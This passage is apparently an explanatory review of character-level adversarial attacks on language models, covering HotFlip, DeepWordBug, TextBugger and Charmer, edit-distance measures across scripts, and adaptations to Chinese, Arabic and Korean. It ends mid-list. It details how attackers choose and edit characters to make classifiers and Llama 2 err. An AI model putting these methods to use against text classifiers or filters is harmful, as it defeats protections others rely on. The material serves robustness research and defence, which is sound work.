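# Do English findings about character attacks hold in other writing systems?

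## What did studies of English conclude about character attacks?

A character attack is a deliberate change to a few characters in a text, meant to make a language model err while people still understand the text. The target may be a classifier, which is a small program that only sorts texts into categories, or one of the large systems behind chatbots. Most of the early experiments used English. In one, a classifier labelled a news item as World news with 57% confidence. The item said that the South African township of Soweto "marks its 100th birthday on Tuesday in a mood of optimism". When Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, changed "mood" to "mooP", the same classifier labelled the item Science and Technology with 95% confidence. The classifier's low confidence in its first label probably made the attack easier.

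Character noise is the same kind of change made at random or by accident, as in typing slips. Noise on a few words does much less damage than an attack on a few words. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) altered a random tenth of the words in English film reviews, and this changed the output of three classifiers in fewer than 3% of cases. When they chose which words to alter, and how, they changed the output in 80% to 95% of cases.

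### The four edits and the search

Character attacks use four basic edits, which *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) illustrates with the word "Computer". Insertion adds a letter ("Comnputer"), deletion removes one ("Compter"), substitution replaces one ("Computnr"), and a swap exchanges two neighbours ("Comptuer"). Researchers usually measure the damage by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. "Hello" and "Helo" are at distance 1, and "Hello" and "Haloo" are at distance 2. A swap is not one of these three operations, so it counts as 2, although a typist would think of it as one slip.

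The attacker also needs to choose which words to edit. DeepWordBug, the method of Gao and colleagues, is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker can submit texts and see the model's outputs but cannot look inside the model. It first scores each word by importance. In the simplest version, the score is F(text) − F(text with that word replaced by "unknown"), where F is the model's confidence in its prediction. A large difference means that the prediction depends on that word. Other versions compare the model's confidence just before and just after it reads the word, or do the same from the end of the text. DeepWordBug then makes one random edit in each word, in order of importance, until it reaches the edit budget, the largest number or share of edits allowed.

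One wrong letter could matter so much because many classifiers of that period looked up each word in a fixed dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that 26 letters yield about 8 billion strings of seven letters, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. Almost any misspelling is therefore missing from the dictionary, and the model treats it as "unknown". So the choice among the four edits should hardly matter, and in their tests it hardly did, except that swaps performed worse because each one used two units of the budget. The argument depends on the fact that in alphabetic spelling, most strings of letters are not words.

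HotFlip works differently because it is a white-box attack, with full access to the model. For each position in the text, it estimates how much the model's error would grow if character a became character b. It does this by subtracting the derivative of the error with respect to a from the derivative with respect to b. A single backward pass through the network gives these derivatives for every possible replacement. A beam search then combines single edits, keeping the ten most promising combinations at each step.

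### Results from 2017 to 2024

The first of these studies to appear concerned noise, and its input was not English at all. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, fed misspelled French, German and Czech to systems that translate into English. They scored the output with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference. In one condition they swapped two inner letters in every word of four letters or more. In another they replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard. For a third they collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays, and inserted them wherever a word in the test texts had a recorded misspelling, which was the case for 40% to 51% of the words. The German scores were these:

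| System | What it reads | Clean text | Swaps | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | words, each built up from its characters | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | single characters | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | subwords, frequent pieces of words from a fixed list | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

Keyboard typos cut translation scores by 82% for charCNN, 90% for char2char and 98% for Nematus, relative to their scores on clean text. The systems with access to characters did slightly better, but none of the three produced a usable translation. The swaps and typos touched nearly every word, which an attacker limited to a few edits could not do.

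Belinkov and Bisk also tested ways to reduce the damage. Google's spelling checker raised the score of Google Translate on naturally misspelled French from 16.7 to 21.4, against 43.3 on clean text, and on German from 18.6 to 25.0, against 38.7. For Czech, whose words take many endings, the checker often offered a long list of candidates, and accepting the first one lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. Training on noisy text helped mainly against the kind of noise in the training set, and models trained only on artificial noise performed poorly on real errors. A later paper, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), reported better results. Training on a mixture of artificial noise recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors, though it made no significant difference on a separate set of noisy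 texts.

So the gain from the same repair differed even among languages that share the Latin script. The study went beyond English, but only to French, German and Czech, which also use Latin letters, put spaces between words and write their vowels, though they add accents. Belinkov and Bisk noted a related limit in the psychological literature on reading scrambled words, most of which had focused on English.

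HotFlip followed a month later with a true attack on an English model, a classifier that takes single characters as input and was trained on 120,000 news items in four categories. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of the characters and needed 4.18% on average. The attack succeeded on more than nine items in ten, even counting only errors that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence. They also asked crowd workers to sort 600 items into the categories, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones. Retraining the classifier on examples of the attack cut the success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, but the classifier remained vulnerable.

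Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight English datasets, allowing up to 30 edits per text. With their best scoring rule for choosing where to edit, a word-level model lost 68% of its accuracy on average and a character-level model lost 48%, compared with 7% and 11% when the places were chosen at random. News items in one of the datasets average about 41 words, so 30 edits can misspell nearly three words in four. In the longest texts, e-mails of about 190 words, 30 edits changed only 16% of the words but still lowered the word-level model's accuracy from 96% to 26%. Gao and colleagues defended using edit distance by citing psychological studies in which people easily read sentences with a few typos.

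Li and colleagues tested an attack called TextBugger on commercial services. TextBugger tries five changes on each important word and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. It can insert a space, delete an inner letter, swap two inner letters, substitute a character that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard ("fo0lish"), or replace the whole word with a near-synonym. The published rates therefore combine character edits with word replacements. The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model first classified correctly that the attack makes it misclassify. On long English film reviews, this rate was 100% against Amazon's and Microsoft's services and 70.1% against Google's, with between 1.2% and 5.7% of the words altered.

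In the accompanying user study, 297 crowd workers gave the right label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the originals, and noticed about 30% of the inserted errors. Like the workers in the HotFlip study, they judged the label rather than the wording. A reader who stumbles over two words in a 200-word film review will still know whether the reviewer liked the film, so these figures support the claim that readers still understand the general meaning, but are little evidence of whether they understand each altered word.

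*ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that, in a comparison that included tweets and e-mails, TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, and calls its success rate an overestimate for that reason. These results and the original TextBugger figures may both be right. TextBugger keeps altering words until the label changes or an automatic measure of meaning shows that the text has drifted too far from the original, so the share of altered words depends on the text and the target. Li and colleagues themselves recorded 32% against one detector of offensive comments. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of edits.

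Li and colleagues also ran the altered texts through a Microsoft spelling checker, which cut the attacks' success rate against five services on the film reviews from 70–100% to 21–32%. Such results gave character attacks a reputation for being easy to defend against. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to show that this reputation was undeserved.

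Charmer ranks positions in the text instead of words, and it counts the gaps between characters as positions so that it can insert characters as well as replace them. A text of L characters therefore has 2L + 1 positions. Charmer puts a blank in each position, keeps the 20 where this damages the model's prediction most, tries every character of the alphabet there, adopts the single most damaging edit, and ranks all positions again. Against BERT, a widely used 2018 model that takes subwords as input, it succeeded on every film-review sentence with an average of 1.47 edits, and on 98.5% of news items with an average of 3.68. Against Llama 2, a chatbot model with 7 billion parameters, a faster version succeeded on 93.5% to 97.1% of inputs, depending on the task. (The paper's text claims more than 95% on every task, but its results table shows a lower rate for one.) Both models are old, and these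 rates may not hold for the much stronger models in use in 2026.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attributed earlier defensive successes to the rules that defenders had imposed on attackers in their tests. An attack could not change the first or last letter of a word, edit a word twice, edit words of fewer than four letters, or use anything but lowercase English letters. Under all these rules, a defence that maps similar spellings to a shared code before the model reads them held the Charmer attack to a success rate of 0.96%. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped only the rule about lowercase English letters, the rate rose to 98.09%. The word-recognition defence of Pruthi and colleagues also failed under relaxed rules. Training BERT on Charmer's examples worked better, cutting the success rate of one-edit attacks from 64% to 20%, while accuracy on clean text fell by about five points.

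According to the literature review in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have since added typos to the instructions people give chatbots, and Gan and colleagues showed in 2024 that well-chosen typos can derail the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

### Five beliefs

Five general beliefs about character attacks come from these studies and from how later work has used them. Not all of these beliefs were well supported even for English.

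1. A small edit distance means a small change. DeepWordBug and Charmer both use edit distance as the limit on how far the altered text may stray from the original, which makes sense only if one character is always a similarly small part of a word.
2. Lightly misspelled text stays readable. The support comes from studies of English readers and from the two labelling experiments with crowd workers.
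3. The four edits are general. Yet TextBugger's inserted spaces work, as Li and colleagues explain, because English separates words with spaces, and its keyboard substitutions presuppose that each key types one character.
4. Character-level models are sturdier. Such models do not need a dictionary, so a misspelled word does not become "unknown". DeepWordBug did hurt the character-level model less, although the two models also differed in architecture. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded the opposite, that character-level models are highly sensitive, because a single changed letter can move a word's internal representation close to that of a different word ("Alps", changed to "llps", ended up nearest to "lips"). Researchers have since extended the hope of sturdiness to byte-level models, which read the raw bytes in which a computer stores text.
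5. Cleaning the text undoes the attack. Spelling checkers removed much of TextBugger's effect, and Charmer showed how much such results owe to restrictions on the attacker.

For a long time, researchers mostly relied on assumptions about whether the English findings hold in other scripts. Japanese, for example, mixes several scripts in one sentence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that researchers designed most attack methods for alphabet-based languages and have not sufficiently explored how the methods apply to other languages.

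### Scripts, and how computers store them

English, Russian and Greek use different alphabets, which are scripts with separate letters for consonants and vowels. In a logographic script such as Chinese, most characters stand for words or meaningful parts of words. In an alphasyllabic script, also called an abugida, the basic unit is a consonant with a vowel marked on it. Examples are Devanagari, which is used for Hindi, and the scripts of Bengali, Tamil, Thai and Tibetan. An abjad, such as the Arabic or Hebrew script, writes mainly consonants and usually leaves out short vowels. Korean has an alphabet but groups its letters, called jamo, into square blocks of one syllable each.

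The word for "book" shows the differences, all the more so because Hindi borrowed its word from Arabic:

| Language | Type of script | "Book" | Pronunciation | Code points | Grapheme clusters | Bytes (UTF-8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | alphabet | book | book | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Russian | alphabet | книга | kniga | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Chinese | logographic | 书 | shū | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hindi | alphasyllabic | किताब | kitāb | 5 | 3 | 15 |
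| Arabic | abjad | كتاب | kitāb | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Korean | alphabet in syllable blocks | 책 | chaek | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The Arabic spelling consists of k, t, long ā and b, and the reader supplies the short i. The Hindi spelling of the same word records the i as a mark attached to the k. The Chinese character contains no letters, so nobody can misspell it by dropping one.

The last three columns count different things. A code point is one numbered entry in Unicode, the international standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts. An entry may be a whole character, like the Chinese one above, or only a mark that attaches to another character, like the Hindi vowel signs. Most programs that insert, delete or replace "a character" operate on a code point.

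A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as one character, and it may consist of one or more code points. The Hindi word has three clusters, and the first joins the consonant k to its vowel sign. If a program deletes only the vowel sign, the cluster remains but its sound changes.

A byte is a unit of computer storage made up of eight binary digits. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter takes two, and a Devanagari or common Chinese character takes three. So a model that reads bytes receives fifteen bytes for the Hindi word and eight for the Arabic one, although the two words sound almost the same.

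Unicode often allows more than one encoding of the same visible text. For example, é can be one code point, or an e followed by a separate accent, and the Korean block 책 can be one code point or three, one for each letter. Normalisation converts equivalent encodings to one standard form, so that a program treats them as identical. It does not correct spelling or merge characters that merely look alike, such as the Latin a and the Cyrillic а.

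## Is one edit the same amount of change in every script?

One edit changes an eighth of the English word "terrible" but half of the Chinese word 糟糕 (zāogāo), which has a similar meaning. A small edit distance can therefore mean a large change, although the English attack studies took it as a sign of a small one. The size of the change depends on the script and on what a program counts as a character.

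### The unit behind the distance

In the paper on the Charmer attack, Abad Rocamora and colleagues define the Levenshtein distance d(S, T) between two strings S and T recursively from the front. Here, S′ and T′ are S and T without their first characters.

- If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
- If both strings start with the same character, that character costs nothing, and d(S, T) = d(S′, T′).
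- Otherwise, d(S, T) = 1 + the smallest of d(S′, T′), d(S′, T) and d(S, T′). These three options stand for substituting, deleting and inserting a character.

The definition works for any sequence of symbols, including grapheme clusters, code points and bytes, and the distance between the same two texts may depend on which unit is used. The table gives the length of five words for "bad" (the Hindi one is closer to "useless") in each unit. The percentages are the share of the word that one edit changes.

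| Language | Word | Grapheme clusters | Code points | Code points, decomposed | Bytes (UTF-8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | terrible | 8 (12.5%) | 8 (12.5%) | 8 (12.5%) | 8 (12.5%) |
| Chinese | 糟糕 (zāogāo) | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) | 6 (16.7%) |
| Hindi | बेकार (bekār) | 3 (33.3%) | 5 (20%) | 5 (20%) | 15 (6.7%) |
| Arabic | سيئ (sayyiʾ) | 3 (33.3%) | 3 (33.3%) | 4 (25%) | 6 (16.7%) |
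| Korean | 나쁜 (nappeun) | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) | 5 (20%) | 6 (16.7%) |

One edit changes the English word least when counted in grapheme clusters, and the Hindi word least when counted in bytes. Deleting the first vowel sign of the Hindi word turns बेकार (bekār) into बकार (bakār), which is one edit in code points, one in clusters ("be" becomes "ba") and three in bytes. Replacing one vowel sign with another is always one edit in code points, but it can be one or two in bytes, depending on where the two signs are in the Unicode table.

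Some characters contain more code points than any in the table. In *Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models*, Velayuthan and Sarveswaran (2024) describe a character in Sinhala, a Sri Lankan language with an alphasyllabic script, that consists of five code points, one of them an invisible joiner. Deleting the whole character takes five edits, while deleting only the joiner takes one. Writing about tokenizers, they argue that programs should keep such clusters whole because a vowel sign cannot stand alone. The argument also applies to attacks, because some changes that a reader would count as one use up the most of an edit budget measured in code points.

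For Korean and Arabic, the distance also depends on which of the equivalent Unicode encodings a text uses. The two encodings of Korean 나쁜 have no code point in common, so the distance between them is 5. For the Arabic word, it is 2. A limit of two edits would prevent an attacker from switching the Korean word from one encoding to the other, although no reader would notice the switch. Normalising both texts before comparing them removes these differences.

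### How many strings are one edit away

The number of strings one edit away from a word depends on the size of the character set as well as the length of the word. Substituting one letter of "terrible" can produce 8 × 25 = 200 strings, because each of the eight letters can be replaced by 25 others. 糟糕 has only two positions, but China's official list of general-use characters has 8,105 entries, so substitution can produce 2 × 8,104 = 16,208 strings, about 81 times as many. Insertions add another 226 strings for the English word and 24,313 for the Chinese one. Deletions add seven and two, since deleting either r of "terrible" gives the same string. In total, 433 strings lie one edit away from "terrible" and 40,523 lie one edit away from 糟糕.

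In Korean, the number of strings one edit can produce depends heavily on the choice of unit. Unicode has 11,172 syllable blocks, so substituting one block of 나쁜 gives 2 × 11,171 = 22,342 strings. But each block combines one of 19 initial consonants, one of 21 vowels and one of 28 endings, counting "no ending". If an edit may change only one of these parts, each block has 18 + 20 + 27 = 65 neighbours and the word has 130, fewer than the English word.

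Some attacks need much more computation when the alphabet is large. Charmer tries every character in the alphabet at 20 positions, so each edit takes 520 trials with 26 letters and 162,100 with 8,105 Chinese characters. Limiting the search to 20 positions keeps the number of trials from growing with the length of the text, but it still grows with the size of the alphabet. A large alphabet would slow HotFlip less, because HotFlip estimates the effect of all replacements at once.

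The larger set also gives the attacker more chances, since a single string that fools the model is enough. But a string counts as an attack only if people still understand it. Most of the 200 English strings are recognisable misspellings, such as "terrable". Most of the 16,208 Chinese strings contain an unrelated character with its own meaning, and the reader has to guess the word from the one character that remains. Attackers in Chinese therefore need a rule for choosing plausible replacements, such as characters with a similar shape or sound. If the rule allows 50 candidates for each character, only 100 strings remain, half as many as for the English word. The raw count is therefore an upper limit, and the number of usable strings depends more on the rule than on the size of the character set.

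### How much information one character carries

Counting strings probably exaggerates the difference between scripts. Information theory measures a character by how hard it is to predict from the text before it. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 8,105 Chinese characters were equally likely at every point, each would carry 13 bits, the maximum for a set of that size. The maximum for the 26 English letters and the space is 4.75 bits. The Chinese character set is 300 times as large, but its maximum is only 2.7 times as high, because bits grow with the logarithm of the number of choices.

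Real text is far more predictable. Neubig and Duh (2014) estimated the information in tweets in 26 languages, as described in *ツイートの情報量について*, a Japanese summary of their English paper *How Much Is Said in a Tweet?*. They collected 120 million tweets in the summer of 2012, took 50,000 for each language, and trained a simple model that predicts each character from the six before it. Chinese had the most information per character, followed by Japanese and Korean, and languages in the Latin script generally had the least. The logarithm of the number of different characters in use accounted for 75% of the variation among the languages. A 140-character English tweet held about 480 bits, or 3.4 bits per character.

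That English figure is high. People guess the next letter of a text much better than a model trained on 50,000 tweets, so estimates based on human guesses are lower. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists earlier estimates for English from 0.6 to 1.77 bits per character, depending on the method. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) reports a guessing experiment that put Ukrainian at about 1.20 bits, against 1.22 for English in a similar 2019 experiment, although Ukrainian has seven more letters. Both experiments ran online and had trouble with cheating and uneven effort. So figures for two languages are comparable only if the method was the same, and a slightly larger alphabet does not guarantee more information per letter.

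Another approach compares whole messages. Google's *Which languages convey the most information in the least space?* (2016), a blog post by the linguist Richard Sproat, gives the example "I don't eat meat", which takes 16 characters in English, including spaces, and four in Chinese: 我不吃肉. If the two sentences carry the same information, each Chinese character carries four times as much as an English one, and a single edit alters a quarter of the message instead of a sixteenth. The HotFlip experiments limited altered characters to 10%, which would allow one edit to the English sentence and none to the Chinese one.

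The assumption that translations carry equal information is rough but has some support. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured how many bytes the same content takes in 1,155 languages. They calculate each language's byte count relative to English by multiplying three ratios: bytes per character in the language, characters in the language per character of English, and characters per byte in English. Burmese needs 5.1 times as many bytes as English. The gaps shrank when they compressed the texts with a standard program, which removes much of the predictable material. A language that had needed four times as many bytes as English then needed about 1.7 times as many. *Information content of text in English and Chinese*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports small differences between languages after compression, with no clear direction.

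If an attacker may alter 1% of a text's bytes, they can alter about five times as many bytes in a Burmese text as in an English text with the same content.

Sproat's group reached a different ranking when it looked beyond characters. It annotated 85 sentences in eight languages for the information that each language's grammar requires, such as the respect for the addressee expressed by the French ending "-ez". Taking several definitions of space together, the group concluded that highly inflected languages like Russian convey the most in a given space and that Chinese is the "least efficient". Anyone weighting edits by information first has to decide whether to count these obligatory details.

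In *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) trained small language models from scratch on Chinese, Korean, Tamil and Georgian, with 38 combinations of language and encoding. For Chinese and Korean, encodings that use fewer symbols per character gave significantly better models. For Tamil and Georgian, the encoding hardly mattered, even when one was seven or eight times as compact as another. Jang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much a single character means in each script. They did not test attacks, but their explanation fits the idea that one Chinese character and one Georgian letter are different amounts of text for a model too.

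### Guarantees stated in edit distance

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a certain distance can alter the classifier's output. The certified radius is the largest distance for which the guarantee holds. A certificate rules out every successful attack within that radius, including unknown ones, whereas testing an attack can only show that a classifier fails. The unit of distance is especially important for certificates because it determines which texts the guarantee covers.

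*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) proposes a method called LipsLev. It calculates a number G such that one edit can never change the margin by more than G, where the margin is the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With a margin of 2.5 and a G of 1, any two edits, anywhere in the text, leave the predicted label unchanged.

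Tests of LipsLev covered four English datasets: news items, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and fake news. On the news items, the best classifier was right 74.8% of the time. It was right and provably safe against one edit for 38.8% of items, and against two edits for 13.9%. Trying every single edit showed that 62.1% of items were safe against one edit, so LipsLev failed to certify many robust texts. On the film-review sentences, LipsLev certified at most 1.83% of texts against two edits for any classifier. The classifiers were small, with a single layer of the kind that LipsLev covers, and the method does not yet work for Transformers, the design behind BERT and today's chatbots.

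Three features of LipsLev suggest that Chinese would be harder.

- **The number of texts to check.** The exhaustive method had to try up to 85,686 variants of a news item. A Chinese text of 60 characters has about 980,000 variants at distance 1, if the attacker may use all 8,105 characters. LipsLev avoids this search, but researchers would lose the exact figure against which to judge its certificates.
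- **The alphabet inside G.** A model represents each character by a list of numbers, its embedding. One factor in G is the larger of two things: the longest embedding, and the greatest distance between any two. For 26 letters there are 325 pairs, and for 8,105 characters nearly 33 million. Unless training keeps all the embeddings close together, G grows and the radius shrinks.
- **The length of the text.** Certified texts tended to be longer. Among film-review sentences, those that LipsLev certified at distance 1 averaged 127 characters, and the others 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues think that one changed character alters the meaning of a long text less. Chinese texts have fewer characters for the same content.

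A Chinese certificate can also guarantee too much. Deleting one character from 我不吃肉 ("I don't eat meat") gives 我吃肉 ("I eat meat"), while the same change in English takes six deletions. Two substitutions turn 糟糕 ("terrible") into 精彩 ("wonderful"), while the English words are eight edits apart. If a classifier of Chinese film reviews has a certified radius of two on a short review whose verdict rests on the word 糟糕, it must wrongly give the same label to the review with 精彩. English has such cases too ("now" and "not" are one letter apart), but in Chinese one or two characters are often a whole word, so a radius of two regularly includes texts that mean the opposite.

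*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) measures distance in words instead. It makes many copies of a text and deletes each word with a fixed probability p of 80%, 90% or 95%. A classifier labels the copies, and the most common label wins. The certified radius is log_p(1 − v/2), rounded down, where v is the winning label's lead over the next label as a share of the votes. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 6 words when p is 90%. Since CERT-ED estimates v from 4,000 copies, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

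The five datasets were all in English. The median radius was two words for news items and film reviews, six for spam e-mails and one set of unreliable news, and eight for satirical news. A radius of two words covers any number of misspelled letters in two words, which suits English character attacks well. But a single inserted space uses up that radius, because changing "terrible" to "terr ible" takes one word substitution and one word insertion.

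For these tests, Huang and colleagues counted whatever is between two spaces as a word. Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a whole sentence could count as one word, and a radius of two would let the attacker rewrite two sentences. Arabic uses spaces, but the single word وبكتابهم means "and with their book". CERT-ED can work with other units, including single characters. For Chinese, a character-based version would bring back the problem of 糟糕 and 精彩, and a word-based version would need a program to divide the text into words. A well-placed typo might also make that program divide the text incorrectly.

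To compare guarantees that use different distances, Huang and colleagues count the texts that each one covers. If an attacker may replace two words of a 38-word news item with any entry from a vocabulary of 50,265, there are 703 ways to pick the two places and 50,264² ways to fill them, which makes about 1.8 trillion texts. By the same kind of count, a radius of one character covers 433 other strings for "terrible" and 40,523 for 糟糕. This difference does not show that the Chinese guarantee is much stronger, because no attacker would use nearly all of the extra strings, which readers would not understand, and because the total depends on a vocabulary that the researcher chooses.

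### Other ways to measure the change

The next table compares four measures on one small edit in each of three languages. The Chinese edit replaces 糟 with 遭, which is pronounced the same. The Korean edit changes the last consonant from n to m, which turns "bad" into "badness".

| Measure | terrible → terrable | 糟糕 → 遭糕 | 나쁜 → 나쁨 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Edit distance in code points | 1 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
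| Edit distance in bytes | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Edit distance in letters or character parts | 1 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

The share of words changed is easy to report and counts the three alterations equally, but it does not distinguish one wrong letter from a completely different word, and it requires a definition of a word. It also tends to be higher in languages that use fewer, longer words per sentence, as several Indian languages do. A typo rate set per word, however, puts fewer typos into such texts.

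The last row of the table depends on splitting characters into parts. For Korean, the parts are letters. For Chinese, Jang and colleagues encode a character as a symbol for its layout followed by its components. 糟 becomes a "left and right" symbol followed by 米 and 曹, and 遭 becomes a different layout symbol followed by 辶 and 曹. One round of splitting reduces 20,902 characters to 3,006 parts, and a second round reduces them to 1,138. Jang and colleagues use the parts as input for models, but counting edits to the parts also gives a distance between characters. By this measure, 糟 is closer to 糕 (one edit) than to an unrelated character. The distance depends on the number of rounds. It also doesn't reflect sound. A person might well type 遭 by mistake for 糟, but 遭 is two edits away, while 槽 (cáo, "trough") is only one.

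Breaking characters down further, into brush strokes, can give different characters the same sequence. 土 ("earth") and 士 ("scholar") both consist of a horizontal stroke, a vertical stroke and another horizontal stroke, in that order, and differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer. A distance computed on sequences of stroke types would be 0 between them.

Visual distance compares pictures of the texts, for instance pixel by pixel. It is small for some pairs that edit distance counts as different, such as the two encodings of the Korean word or a Latin a and a Cyrillic а, because the pictures are the same or nearly so. But it varies with the font, and a small difference in the picture can matter a lot to a reader. In Arabic, بيت ("house") and بنت ("girl") differ only in the dots on the middle letter. Visual distance also treats a replacement that sounds right but looks wrong as a large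 change, even though many readers could work out the original word by saying the replacement aloud.

The size of an edit could instead be measured by how many bits of information the altered character carries in its context. Changing the u after a q would then count as almost no change, and changing a Chinese character would usually count as more than changing an English letter. This measure needs a language model to predict the characters, and a model trained on little text will overstate the information in every character. That problem would affect most of the languages for which robustness research is scarce. Bits also measure surprise rather than importance. Altering a rare surname in a film review would count as a large edit, though it hardly affects whether the review is favourable.

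## How have English attacks been adapted to other scripts, and how well do they work?

An English character attack has two parts, a search for the places in a text where an edit does the most harm and a set of edits to make there. Researchers who adapted such attacks to Chinese, Arabic and Tibetan kept the search nearly unchanged but had to replace most of the edits. In these scripts, deleting, inserting or swapping code points often produces text that nobody would type, or turns one word into another.

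### What becomes of the four edits

Substitution works in every script, but the sensible replacements differ. To type Chinese, most people enter a word's pronunciation in Latin letters, a spelling called pinyin, and pick the characters from a list. A slip therefore produces a complete but wrong character. Huang and Chen (2024) note in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* that the stroke errors of handwriting do not occur with this way of typing, so attackers usually replace a character with one that sounds the same, or split it into its parts. For example, 稚, the second character of a word for "naive", splits into 禾 and 隹, which look much like the original side by side but count as two edits by edit distance.

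Older models often treated a misspelled English word as unknown. A wrong Chinese character is usually in the model's vocabulary and has its own meaning, so the model receives wrong information instead of none.

English attacks can also swap in a capital letter, as when HotFlip turned "mood" into "mooP". This has no counterpart in most scripts, including Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and the scripts of India and Southeast Asia, because they have no capital letters.

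Arabic letters join up, and most change shape depending on whether they start a word, fall in the middle, end it or stand alone. Ordinary Arabic text stores only the letter, and the display software picks the shape. An attacker can therefore replace any letter without visibly breaking the word, but how similar two letters look depends on their position. For example, ن (n) and ي (y) differ only in their dots in the middle of a word but look quite different at the end.

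Insertion is much less useful against Chinese text, which has no spaces between words, because an inserted space or symbol stands out and simple rules can remove it. *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) leaves such edits out of its tests on Chinese for that reason. But in some alphasyllabic scripts, an insertion can be invisible. *Robust Neural Machine Translation for Abugidas by Glyph Perturbation* (Kaing, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows a Burmese syllable that looks the same whether its last vowel sign is stored once or twice.

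Deleting a character in Chinese removes a word or half of one. For example, 我不吃肉 ("I don't eat meat") becomes "I eat meat" when it loses 不 ("not"). In Hindi, deleting the first consonant of किताब (kitāb, "book") leaves the vowel sign i with nothing to attach to, and most programs display the sign next to a dotted circle that marks the missing letter. Deleting the long ā from the Arabic word for "book", كتاب (kitāb), gives كتب, which can mean "books" or "he wrote". The last letter also changes shape because it now joins the letter before it.

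Swaps differ most from script to script. The Hindi word has five code points, so it has four adjacent pairs to swap. Swapping the first pair puts a vowel sign at the start of the word, with no consonant to attach to. Swapping either of the next two pairs puts two vowel signs on one consonant, which Hindi spelling does not allow. Only the last swap gives a possible spelling, कितबा (kitabā). In Arabic, two of the three possible swaps in كتاب produce real words: كاتب ("writer") and كتبا ("the two of them wrote"). In the Thai word ผู้ ("person"), one of Kaing and colleagues' examples, swapping the vowel sign and the tone mark makes no visible difference.

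The choice among the four edits hardly mattered in the English tests, but it matters a great deal in these scripts because an edit may be invisible, be impossible to display, or change the meaning.

### The search needs little change

Zhang and colleagues adapted two English attacks, TextBugger and PWWS, to test a defence for Chinese classifiers. They kept TextBugger's search, which finds the most important sentences by running the model on each one separately, then measures how far the model's confidence falls when each word is removed. Of TextBugger's five ways to alter a word, they kept only whole-word replacement, and they replaced its near-synonyms with at most 40 strings of characters per word that sound or look like the original. PWWS, which originally replaced words with synonyms, uses the same candidates in their version, so the two adapted attacks differ only in how they choose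 and order the words to replace.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a random attack, which uses the same candidates but picks the words at random. The table gives success rates against a Chinese version of BERT on 1,000 texts from each dataset, when the attacker could change any number of characters and when it could change at most 20%.

| Attack | Hotel and product reviews, no limit | Reviews, at most 20% | News, no limit | News, at most 20% |
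|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger, adapted | 97.45% | 69.26% | 58.43% | 43.21% |
| PWWS, adapted | 83.62% | 67.66% | 81.31% | 25.64% |
| Random words | 52.77% | 8.19% | 80.59% | 2.56% |

With a 20% limit, choosing the words well made the attack more than eight times as successful on reviews and about 17 times as successful on news. Without a limit, the random attack beat TextBugger on news, but it changed an average of 61% of the characters in its successful texts, against 15% for TextBugger. Few readers could follow a text in which most characters are wrong, so the success rates without a limit are weak evidence about character attacks.

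The search also helped in Arabic, though less. Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, edited one word in each book review. The classifier's accuracy fell by 2.24 percentage points when they chose the word with one of DeepWordBug's scoring rules, and by 1.20 points when they chose it at random.

Such a ranking works in any language once the text is divided into words, which for Chinese takes another program.

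### Chinese: four sources of replacements

*Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what an English attack needs to work in Chinese.

1. A program called Jieba divides the text into words, so that the attack does not replace part of a longer word by accident.
2. The attack scores the words as the simplest version of DeepWordBug does, by how far the model's confidence falls when "unknown" takes a word's place.
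3. Starting with the highest score, the attack tries several replacements for each word and keeps the most harmful one. It stops when the label changes.

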